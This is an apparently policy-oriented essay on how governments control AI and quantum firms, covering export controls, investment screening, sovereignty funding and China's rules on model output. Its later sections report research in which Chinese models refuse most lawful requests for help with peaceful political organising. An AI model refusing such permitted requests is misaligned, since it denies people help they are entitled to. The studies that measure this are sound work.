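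Investors might leave before the government seizes a company. jhallard describes a spiral in which the threat alone lowers the company's value, the lower value makes it harder to raise money, and the government has to guarantee the company's debts in return for board seats. Other developers would suffer too if investors thought those companies might be seized next.

Taking one company would also leave its rivals free to overtake it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which is sceptical of a US national AI project, lists as an open research question how such a project could bring in other developers at home and abroad. A government that seized every company in the country would leave its researchers no domestic rival to join, but it would lose the competition that had made the companies move quickly.

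#### A quantum hardware firm

More of a quantum company's value is in physical equipment than an AI company's is. The state could take its processors, refrigerators, lasers and any factory it owned, and a competitor could not copy them from a file. The company would have few customers to lose in a takeover, and some of those would be government agencies.

A government that seized a quantum computer would have difficulty keeping staff and getting parts. Engineers have to recalibrate the machine frequently, and the people who built it know its faults best. Some components have only a few suppliers. Many superconducting machines, for example, use refrigerators from Bluefors, a Finnish company that an American seizure order would not cover. If the staff left, the government might keep the machine running for a while but could not easily improve it, and today's quantum computers are valuable mainly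 as steps towards better ones.

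## Export controls, investment screening and domestic supply

A government can seize a company's property at home, but it needs other powers to control what foreigners buy from domestic companies and whether they can buy the companies themselves. Export controls require a licence before listed items, software or knowledge can go to foreign persons or countries. Investment screening lets officials block the sale of a domestic company or attach conditions to the sale. Governments also build up domestic supply, which limits the damage when another country uses its own controls.

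Countries without a leading AI developer are the most vulnerable to foreign controls. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. A British bank or French hospital that relies on a foreign frontier model depends on both the company that supplies it and the government that can order that company to cut off access.

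### From a control list to a licence

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, normally agree which dual-use products to control. They decide by consensus, and Russia is a member. Russia obstructed updates after 2022, so the United States and its allies wrote national controls instead, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, a summary of research by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS).

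Spain restricted exports of quantum computers in May 2023. The German research network DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024) dates the equivalent documents to February 2024 in France, April in Britain, May in Canada and July in Germany. The United States followed in September with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). Under that rule, an American exporter goes through four steps:

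1. The company compares its product with the list. The quantum entries cover complete computers, powerful refrigerators, low-temperature electronics, purified silicon and germanium, and the software and knowledge needed to make many of these things.
2. If the product is on the list, the company needs authorisation to send it to any country, including an ally.
3. If the destination has adopted equivalent controls, a standing exception provides the authorisation. Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain are among the countries that qualify.
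4. Otherwise, the company applies for a licence. Officials presume approval for a group of friendly countries and denial for countries such as China and Russia. For the rest, they consider whether the export could add to the military strength of a country such as China or destabilise a region.

British export controls can cover information as well as physical goods. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague over the phone can count as a transfer, according to Hogan Lovells' *New export controls*. Companies that register can use a general licence for sales to the EU, the United States and several other allies.

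### The thresholds for quantum computers

The American rule measures a quantum computer by its number of working physical qubits, before any error correction, and by the average error rate of its C-NOT gate. This gate flips one qubit depending on the state of another.

| Working physical qubits | Needs a licence if errors per 1,000 operations are no more than |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.1 |
| 100 to 199 | 1 |
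| 200 to 349 | 2 |
| 350 to 499 | 3 |
| 500 to 699 | 4 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 5 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 6 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A computer that makes two errors per 1,000 operations therefore needs a licence if it has 250 qubits but not if it has 150. Annealers are exempt whatever their size. This entry would cover D-Wave's planned 10,000-qubit general-purpose machine but not its planned annealer.

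Several countries adopted the same figures without explaining them. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reports that when New Scientist asked governments for their reasons in 2024, Britain replied that giving them would endanger national security. Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of IonQ, said he had "no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers". A French embassy spokesperson said that the limits came from years of negotiation under Wassenaar and from scientific analyses of the machines' performance. DFN objected that the limits cover machines too weak for any practical use.

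The US Bureau of Industry and Security explained some of the thresholds in its rule. Larger machines can tolerate worse qubits and still correct their errors, so the thresholds become looser down the table. The tolerable error rate levels off at about ten per 1,000 for machines of around 2,000 qubits. The bureau chose 34 qubits because it expected the next generation of machines to reach that number at the specified error rates, and considered this a sign of great technical sophistication.

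That is a weak reason for choosing 34. A complete description of 34 qubits takes 2³⁴ numbers, or about 17 billion. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server, so an ordinary computer can simulate the smallest machine on the list. Google estimated in 2026 that breaking elliptic-curve encryption would take just under 500,000 physical qubits, about 250 times the number in the table's last row.

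The controls make more sense as an attempt to slow rivals years before a dangerous machine exists, which the IISS researchers call "anticipatory containment". It is hard to judge whether that is worthwhile without the analyses behind the thresholds. But a quantum company can at least read the thresholds and work out whether its next product needs a licence, whereas an AI developer cannot check whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, because the US benchmark is secret.

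### Foreign researchers

The US Commerce Department's usual rule on deemed exports would have required American laboratories to get a licence for every Chinese, Russian or Iranian physicist who worked on the listed quantum items. The department decided that this would be "devastating" to progress in the field, because more than half of American degrees related to quantum science go to temporary residents.

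It issued a general licence instead. Employers may share the technology with such researchers, but must report each year what they shared and with whom, and tell the department within 30 days if one of them leaves. Zhang (2024) explains in *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* that the licence doesn't cover people who work for a company headquartered in a country of concern. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the bureau, told Zhang that the department was probably gathering information to decide later whether to tighten the rule.

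The reports burden small companies without export lawyers, though much less than individual licences would. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took nearly the opposite approach to AI when it required a licence for Anthropic's foreign employees to use the company's new models. The department had asked the quantum industry for comments on such a requirement before imposing one, but it gave Anthropic no such warning.

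### What changed after 2024

The European Union could not easily adopt a common quantum control while Wassenaar was deadlocked, so six member states wrote their own. In November 2025 the EU added an entry for quantum computers, 4A506, to its common control list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update covered risks that EU governments wanted to address but the international groups had not unanimously agreed on. Britain scheduled matching regulations for 16 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025).

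The EU updated its list again on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* lists changes mainly to chipmaking equipment, electronics, special materials and aerospace, and none to quantum computers. In the United States, Executive Order 14413 of June 2026 called for closer coordination with allies to keep quantum-enabling technology from adversaries.

The common EU entry should close a gap between national controls. Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence to sell equipment to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, which reportedly then bought its refrigerators from Bluefors before Finland had fully introduced its own controls. Because these refrigerators have two main suppliers, controls on them work only if both suppliers' governments enforce them.

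Even a well-coordinated control can lose its effect as the target country learns to make the product. Within two years of the first controls, Chinese organisations began factory production of their own dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum processors to near absolute zero. In *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, Elias Huber argues that the restrictions solved the Chinese suppliers' hardest problem, persuading laboratories to try an unproven local product. Huber accepts that the controls disrupted Chinese research in the short term. However, Chinese planners had expected the controls since 2018 and might have made much of this progress anyway.

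### Kop's test, applied to refrigerators

In *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security*, Kop (2026) proposes testing whether a quantum control restricts trade as little as possible, is sufficient for security, and preserves innovation. Kop, who founded Stanford's Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, wants governments to avoid controlling so much that they discourage publication and new companies, or so little that they give away capabilities that take years to rebuild. In a few "red-zone" areas, refusal would be the default.

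The refrigerator control is a good one to test, because it covers a real product that many quantum computers need.

The export control exempts refrigerators below a certain cooling power, which laboratories mostly use for basic research, although the bureau admits that the line between research and development is not clear-cut. Allies with equivalent controls can buy larger refrigerators without an individual licence. It would be hard to design a much lighter rule that still kept large refrigerators from Chinese buyers.

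**Security.** In 2024 a handful of companies in allied countries made these machines at industrial scale, so refusing to export one could prevent a buyer from getting it. Now that China makes its own, a refusal mainly delays the buyer and perhaps forces it to accept a worse machine.

Under export controls, Western laboratories can still get the refrigerators they need, but the manufacturers lose Chinese customers to Chinese competitors, along with revenue that could have paid for better designs.

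On this evidence, the control was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Governments could reasonably keep it while Chinese refrigerators are worse than European ones, but they should set a date to check whether that is still true. People who accept Kop's test may still disagree about the result, because they have to decide how much a delay of a few years is worth without knowing when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive.

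### China's proposed controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. The prohibited exports would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems.

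The main distinction for AI companies is between sending the technology abroad and letting foreigners use it from China. A company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology in a foreign data centre, but foreign customers who used the same model through a website, app or programming interface would not be affected, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

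The American order of June 2026 had done the opposite, cutting off customers who received only a model's answers. China's distinction is closer to the ordinary meaning of an export, and it lets companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep selling abroad. China may still tighten its rules, because Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

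The proposal also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as would Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. Countries that hope to gain technological sovereignty by running downloaded Chinese models on their own computers can keep the versions they have, but if China adopts the draft, later versions could need Beijing's approval before anyone abroad can download them.

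Exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day of the announcement, although the controls were only a draft. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics said this applied even to exports already under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). Registration lets officials see who is sending what to whom before they settle the final list, though it does not itself block a transfer. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and a final list does not appear to have taken effect by early December.

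China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the trade truce with the United States was fragile, and warned that Washington might retaliate. Both readings can be right, since even a routine revision can give Beijing something to bargain with.

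### Britain's conditions on Oxford Ionics

A foreign company can also obtain a technology by buying the business that makes it. CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies* explains how Britain screens such purchases under the National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022:

- A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that develops or produces quantum technology in Britain. The same applies in 16 other sensitive sectors.
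- Officials in the Cabinet Office have an initial 30 days to review the deal. In the year to March 2025 they cleared more than 95% of notified deals in that time.
- After a longer investigation, a minister can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it.
- A deal that needed approval and went ahead without it has no legal effect. The buyer risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals risk up to five years in prison.

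In 2025 IonQ agreed to buy Oxford Ionics, a British company that builds quantum computers from trapped ions, for about $1.1 billion. A lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *UK Set to Review Acquisition of Quantum Startup on National Security Grounds* (2025) expected officials to ask whether Oxford Ionics' intellectual property might move to the United States and come under American export controls. If it had, Britain would have needed US permission to use some British inventions.

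The minister allowed the purchase on 11 September 2025 with two conditions, set out in the UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025). The companies must keep current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' hardware in Britain, where the government can have it independently tested. They must also keep the science, engineering and infrastructure work there, along with qualified staff, manufacturing capacity and intangible assets such as patents.

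These conditions protect what Britain would find hardest to replace. If IonQ closed the Oxford laboratory, the government could enforce the order. Britain also acted before the sale, which is much easier than taking control afterwards, as the Dutch government had to do with Nexperia. But the order cannot make physicists stay in Oxford, and American law still applies to IonQ. Its headquarters will decide which products to develop, and the US Air Force is one of its largest customers.

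Three months later Britain also attached conditions to the American purchase of Oxford Instruments' refrigerator business. The UK government's *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025) requires the companies to keep making dilution refrigerators in Britain, and to keep supplying and servicing them for government projects on reasonable commercial terms. In both cases the government imposed conditions to secure its supply even though the buyer came from Britain's closest ally.

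### Sovereignty programmes in Britain, France and the EU

Governments that fear losing access to foreign technology are funding some of their own. The figures below for the British quantum strategy and the EU's Quantum Flagship come from The Quantum Insider, and the figure for British quantum computing comes from CMS.

| Programme | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Quantum Strategy | £2.5 billion | Ten-year programme, under way |
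| UK quantum computing | £670 million | Government commitment from 2025 |
| UK Sovereign AI fund | Up to £500 million | Open |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £750 million | In development |
| French national quantum plan | €1.8 billion, public and private | Began in 2021 |
| PROQCIMA, France | Up to €500 million | Began in 2024 with five companies |
| EU Quantum Flagship | €1 billion | Began in 2018 |
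| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | €500 million | In operation since 2025 |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion target | EU governments approved the legal basis in January 2026 |

#### Public computing

Public supercomputers let researchers and small companies train models without renting machines from an American cloud company. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced AI chips, and JUPITER has about 24,000. The EU wants each planned gigafactory to have about 100,000, which would bring it closer in size to the clusters that train frontier models. Private investors are supposed to provide most of the money for the gigafactories.

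#### Companies and procurement

France has the EU's best-known AI developer, Mistral. Its largest recent backer was the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025. The French state supports Mistral as a customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use the company's models on infrastructure under French control.

Through its PROQCIMA programme, the French defence procurement agency supports five companies with competing quantum computer designs. It plans to drop the weaker ones over time and aims for two French-designed prototypes by 2032. DARPA's similar programme also accepts foreign companies.

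Britain has promised to spend up to £100 million as an early customer for British AI chips that meet a set standard. Kendall announced an AI hardware plan in April 2026. In October 2025, the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services that score well on sovereignty, which covers factors such as whose law governs the supplier and where its components come from.

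#### Planned laws

In 2025 the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to help at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and a Quantum Act to coordinate research and manufacturing. Neither appears to be in force as of early December 2026. EU laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which often takes more than a year.

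### The effect of the June restriction

In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's models and made no exception for allies. Six weeks earlier, Kendall had set out a British policy that relied on allies. Britain would keep using the best foreign technology, specialise in a few areas, and become a "keystone" that other countries could not exclude without harming themselves.

The House of Commons science and technology committee concluded that the episode had exposed "shortcomings" in this approach, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. It wants access to key technologies that cannot be cut off "at the whim" of a foreign government. It also asked ministers to say what they would build at home, what they would get from trusted partners and what they would share with wider alliances. The government has refused, on national-security grounds, to list the capabilities it considers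 sovereign. The committee replied that this secrecy probably hides nothing from Russia or China but leaves British companies "in the dark".

The committee is right about the list, since a company can't invest to fill a gap the government won't name. But the June restriction is weaker evidence for building a British frontier model. It was short and covered only two models, so customers could go back to an older one or use a competitor's. A hospital could protect itself from another such interruption fairly cheaply by keeping a second supplier and a downloaded model good enough for urgent work.

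A longer or wider restriction would be much more serious. OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government for part of the same period, so foreign companies could not switch to the newest American alternative. If the US government kept the best models at home for years, foreign companies would have to compete with weaker tools, and foreign security agencies would have to defend networks without the best ones. Domestic supply is expensive insurance against such a restriction, and its value to a government depends on how likely the government thinks the restriction is.

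### The case against domestic supply

#### Small markets

A developer spends most of its money before it has sold anything, so it needs many customers. British companies also struggle to find investors for the later, more expensive stages of growth. The parliamentary committee blames a shortage of large specialist funds, and says that British discoveries often end up "commercialised abroad". The British government has committed £670 million to quantum computing, less than IonQ paid for Oxford Ionics alone. The government can start companies with funding on this scale, but it cannot outbid foreign buyers for those that succeed.

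#### Duplicated spending

Most countries waste money if each pays for its own version of the same machine. CNAS's *Quantum Computing's Industrial Challenge* (2026) warns the United States and Europe against turning self-reliance into "costly fragmentation". Bosticco (2026) argues that the EU lacks strategic principles for its quantum policy and should choose priorities, with complementary programmes.

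Some duplication is useful while nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will work. The EU's joint supercomputing programme, for example, chose six countries to host quantum computers and deliberately bought different types. Duplication is harder to justify for AI, where most developers train similar models on similar chips.

#### Slower science

A policy of self-reliance can cut researchers off from the foreign equipment and colleagues they learn from. Huber notes in the RUSI commentary that the Chinese company Precilaser has sold nearly a hundred sets of lasers to Harvard. Huber recommends that Britain monitor its dependence on Chinese parts, especially for military use, but keep buying them where they are good, because the West is unlikely to stay ahead in every part of the field. A laboratory limited to domestic or allied suppliers would sometimes pay more for worse lasers.

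#### Chips and cloud services

Countries that build their own computing capacity often still depend on foreign chips. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and Mistral's own data centre all use chips from Nvidia, an American company. American companies also dominate the European cloud market, where a 2025 study put European providers' share at about 15%. The US government could stop the sale of new chips to Europe as easily as it stopped access to a model.

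Supporters can fairly reply that chips Europe has installed are different from a service it rents. JUPITER and any open model on it would have kept running throughout the June restriction. Its chips will probably remain good enough for a few years, which would give Europe time to negotiate or find another supplier. That temporary independence is worth having, but it is much less than the full independence politicians sometimes promise.

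Europe's position is stronger in quantum technology, because American companies need European parts. If the United States cut off European customers, Finland could block exports of Bluefors refrigerators. Britain had similar leverage through Oxford Instruments, but it let an American group buy the company's refrigerator business and must now rely mainly on export licences and the conditions it attached to the sale.

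## How China directs companies, laboratories and model behaviour

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders around the world. The Chinese government could seize one of them more easily than the US government could seize OpenAI. But it has less reason to, because it already has a lot of influence over what they build, who buys it and how their models answer questions. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering".

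### How officials influence private companies

#### Plans and money

China's legislature passed the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). It sets out what ministries, provincial governments and banks should support, but does not order companies such as DeepSeek to build particular models. Companies adjust their own plans to get that support. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, Paul Triolo notes that some large banks were aiming to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30%.

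China's goals for AI include high-performance chips, the basic software that runs on them, and research into how models reach their decisions, according to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. For quantum technology, the plan calls for a general-purpose computer that can correct its own errors, larger specialised machines, and a communication network that links satellites with stations on the ground. The list gives no target number of qubits.

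The plan also offers leading companies in state research projects more say over the technical approach, their partners and how to divide the money. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, explains in the DigiChina collection that many Chinese discoveries are made in state universities and institutes, which know little about markets. The government therefore wants to set the goal and leave more of the engineering to companies.

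#### Customers and computing power

The Chinese state is also a very large customer. The plan promises more government purchases of Chinese-developed products and encourages agencies to buy or lease computing services. The Cairo Review reports that the body supervising the largest state-owned companies has urged them to invest in computing and support open-source AI. A developer that hopes to sell to state banks and power companies has a strong reason to follow official priorities, even if no official orders it to.

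The Chinese government is building a national network that monitors computing power and sends work to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, attributes this mainly to American chip controls, which force China to get more out of the chips it has. She cites a state-backed research institute's figures for cloud use, which are about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Cloud use is lower in China because many agencies and state-owned companies run their own small data centres.

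EUCLERA's translation of the plan presents the network as a way to match supply with demand and reduce costs for small companies. In a shortage, officials who schedule computing power could also decide which developer trains its next model first, although the plan does not say they will do this.

#### Party organisations and special shares

Under the Communist Party's constitution, any workplace with at least three party members should have a party organisation, and Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the party organisation has a smaller formal role, mainly seeing that the company follows the law and party policy. The organisation gives officials a channel into the company, but this doesn't show who would prevail if officials and the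 company disagreed about a model.

A board seat gives the state more definite influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. The US government holds stakes of a similar size in quantum companies, but they give it much less influence.

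#### Travel and foreign sales

Journalists reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The apparent aim was to stop people from revealing secrets or taking jobs abroad.

Officials can also stop a founder from selling to a foreign buyer. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent developer that had started in China and moved to Singapore. China's commerce ministry opened a review the next month, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase even though Manus had moved. The export controls that China proposed in October would also let officials veto some transfers of technology.

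### The rules on what models may write

Chinese officials can use plans, government purchases and board seats to influence almost any industry. In AI, they also regulate models' answers, which is the most direct way to keep models consistent with the state's objectives.

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise the most important provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration before the launch of any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article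 21 provides for penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

A developer normally goes through these steps:

1. It tests its training data and its model, and prepares a report.
2. It submits the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and officials put their own questions to the model.
3. If the regulator is satisfied, it registers the service, and the developer can launch it.
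4. The developer monitors the service after launch and repeats the assessment after important updates.

By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia. A developer cannot legally launch a covered service in China without completing registration, whereas the official position in the United States is that developers may release a model without permission. The Chinese rules have a significant gap because they cover only services for the public in China. A company can use a model internally, or offer it only abroad, without registering it.

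The regulator also checks services that are already running. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

### The official test

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, sets out how to assess a service. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its purposes is to support registration, so a developer would have trouble justifying a decision to ignore it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

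The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern the political system, national security and other prohibited content, including terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, mainly concern sensitive uses such as medicine.

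The developer builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. Testers then draw random samples from each:

| What the questions test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the risks in each check |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden requests | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
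| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), and the developer can decide how to distribute the remaining 870.

A developer can't pass by making its model avoid Chinese politics altogether, because there is a limit on wrong refusals. The bank of permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. The model has to discuss the political system without writing anything the state forbids.

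#### One model's results

Suppose that a company wants to launch a new chatbot. All the results below are invented, but the pass marks are real.

The company begins with its training data. It samples a website, finds illegal or "unhealthy" material in 6% of the pages and drops the site, because the limit is 5%. After filtering the rest of its text, it has people check 4,000 items. They find 120 bad ones, so 97% are clean, above the required 96%. Software also checks a tenth of all the text, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

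People then read 1,000 of the model's answers and find a listed risk in 70, for a score of 93%. Software checks its own sample of 1,000 and finds a problem in 85, for a score of 91.5%. Both scores pass. The model also refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden requests, or 97%.

It then refuses 24 of the 300 permitted questions (8%), so it fails. The company trains it to refuse less often and tests it again. This time it refuses only 14 permitted questions (4.7%), but it also answers a few more forbidden ones, refusing 286 of 300 (95.3%). The model now passes, though it would have failed if it had answered two more forbidden questions.

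Because the samples are small, a model that wrongly refused 6% of all permitted questions would still pass that part of the test more than a quarter of the time.

The 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in every 1,000, but it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. A service should also have a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and must screen what users type. It must warn users that it may suspend them if they repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material.

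Developers write the question banks themselves, which gives them some room to choose easy questions. The translators of the Standardization Administration of China's text also doubt that the stricter requirements can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Developers are probably least likely to neglect the political requirements, because officials put their own questions to the models and can easily see a forbidden answer.

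### What researchers have measured

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each of them 100 times. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the five American ones:

| Model | Refusals in Chinese |
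|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu's findings point towards regulation as a cause of Chinese models' refusals, although the study could not prove it. Other causes are possible, such as training on text that censors had already cleaned. If that training were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter a great deal. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese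 models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect.

In a later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what triggers refusals. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which were identical except for the place names and the word for the government.

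| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% refused | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% refused | 0% | 0.3% |

Changing the place names more than tripled the Chinese models' refusals, which general caution cannot explain. The American models also treated China differently, so Chinese rules may not explain the whole effect.

The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people act together. They refused 60% of requests for help organising others, compared with 33% of requests only to express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of requests to organise it. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese social media censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were stricter than those censors, refusing 42% of requests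 that merely criticised a government. Three of the four could correctly classify almost all such criticism as not organising anyone, so mistaking it for organising does not explain their refusals.

Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of political requests with refusals of other harmful requests. The Chinese models' extra political caution was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two permissive American models. The place-name experiment is much stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself.

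Counting only refusals can miss evasive answers, such as advice to use official channels. These made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An evasive answer might do well in the official test, since it contains nothing forbidden and a tester may not count it as a refusal. That could explain why evasions were more common in Chinese, but nobody has shown that it does.

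US government testers have measured political bias in Chinese models' answers as well as refusals to answer. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that its answers agreed on average with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An earlier evaluation published by NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. The testers work for a government that competes with China, but their results agree with the academic studies on the main point.

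Chinese state influence also reaches models that Beijing doesn't regulate. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to research reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Developers everywhere train on text from the internet, and much of the Chinese text comes from state media or has passed through censors.

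It is less clear how much of the slant remains when foreign companies build on downloaded Chinese models. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, found that developers struggled to remove it. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs and a second model, created from the first, that acknowledged the camps. The results may differ because developers can adapt a model in many ways. A company that wants to use a Chinese model should test its own version.

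### The American purchasing rule on bias

The US government also has a rule about political bias in AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and are politically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

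The White House budget office explained in December 2025 how suppliers should show that they comply. An agency normally asks for the company's rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases it may ask for more, such as bias test results or the standing instructions the company gives its model. Suppliers do not generally have to hand over their models' weights.

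| | Chinese rules | American purchasing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of covered services to the public in China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| How they show it | A security assessment and registration | Documents and contract terms |
| Numerical pass marks | Yes, in the national standard | None across the government |
| Result of failure | No legal launch, or penalties | Loss of the contract, and possibly the cost of removing the model |

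The Chinese and American governments both want models to reflect their own idea of a proper answer, but China restricts companies far more. A shop in Shanghai can choose only among chatbots that satisfy the regulator, while one in Texas can use any chatbot, however partisan. American developers can also refuse the government's terms and keep their other customers.

Critics reasonably object that the American order's use of "neutral" is itself political, because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A model that satisfies one administration could therefore fail to satisfy the next. The rule may also affect people outside government, because training a separate model for federal customers costs money and a company might instead change the version that everyone uses.

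The Constitution limits how far Washington could extend the rule. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition regulated their speech outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, the government may choose the model it buys but would have trouble requiring the supplier to make all its products neutral.

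The purchasing rule could become stricter if agencies test for bias themselves. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the government's central purchasing agency evaluate AI before federal agencies buy it, though that work is not limited to political bias.

### How two quantum laboratories became public

In quantum technology, China's government has taken a larger role partly because private companies left. Alibaba had worked on quantum computing since 2015, when it set up a laboratory with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In November 2023 Alibaba's research arm closed its quantum laboratory, reportedly cutting about 30 jobs, and donated the equipment to Zhejiang University, a public university. In January 2024 the search company Baidu said it would give its quantum laboratory and equipment to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, a public institute that the city government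 helped to found.

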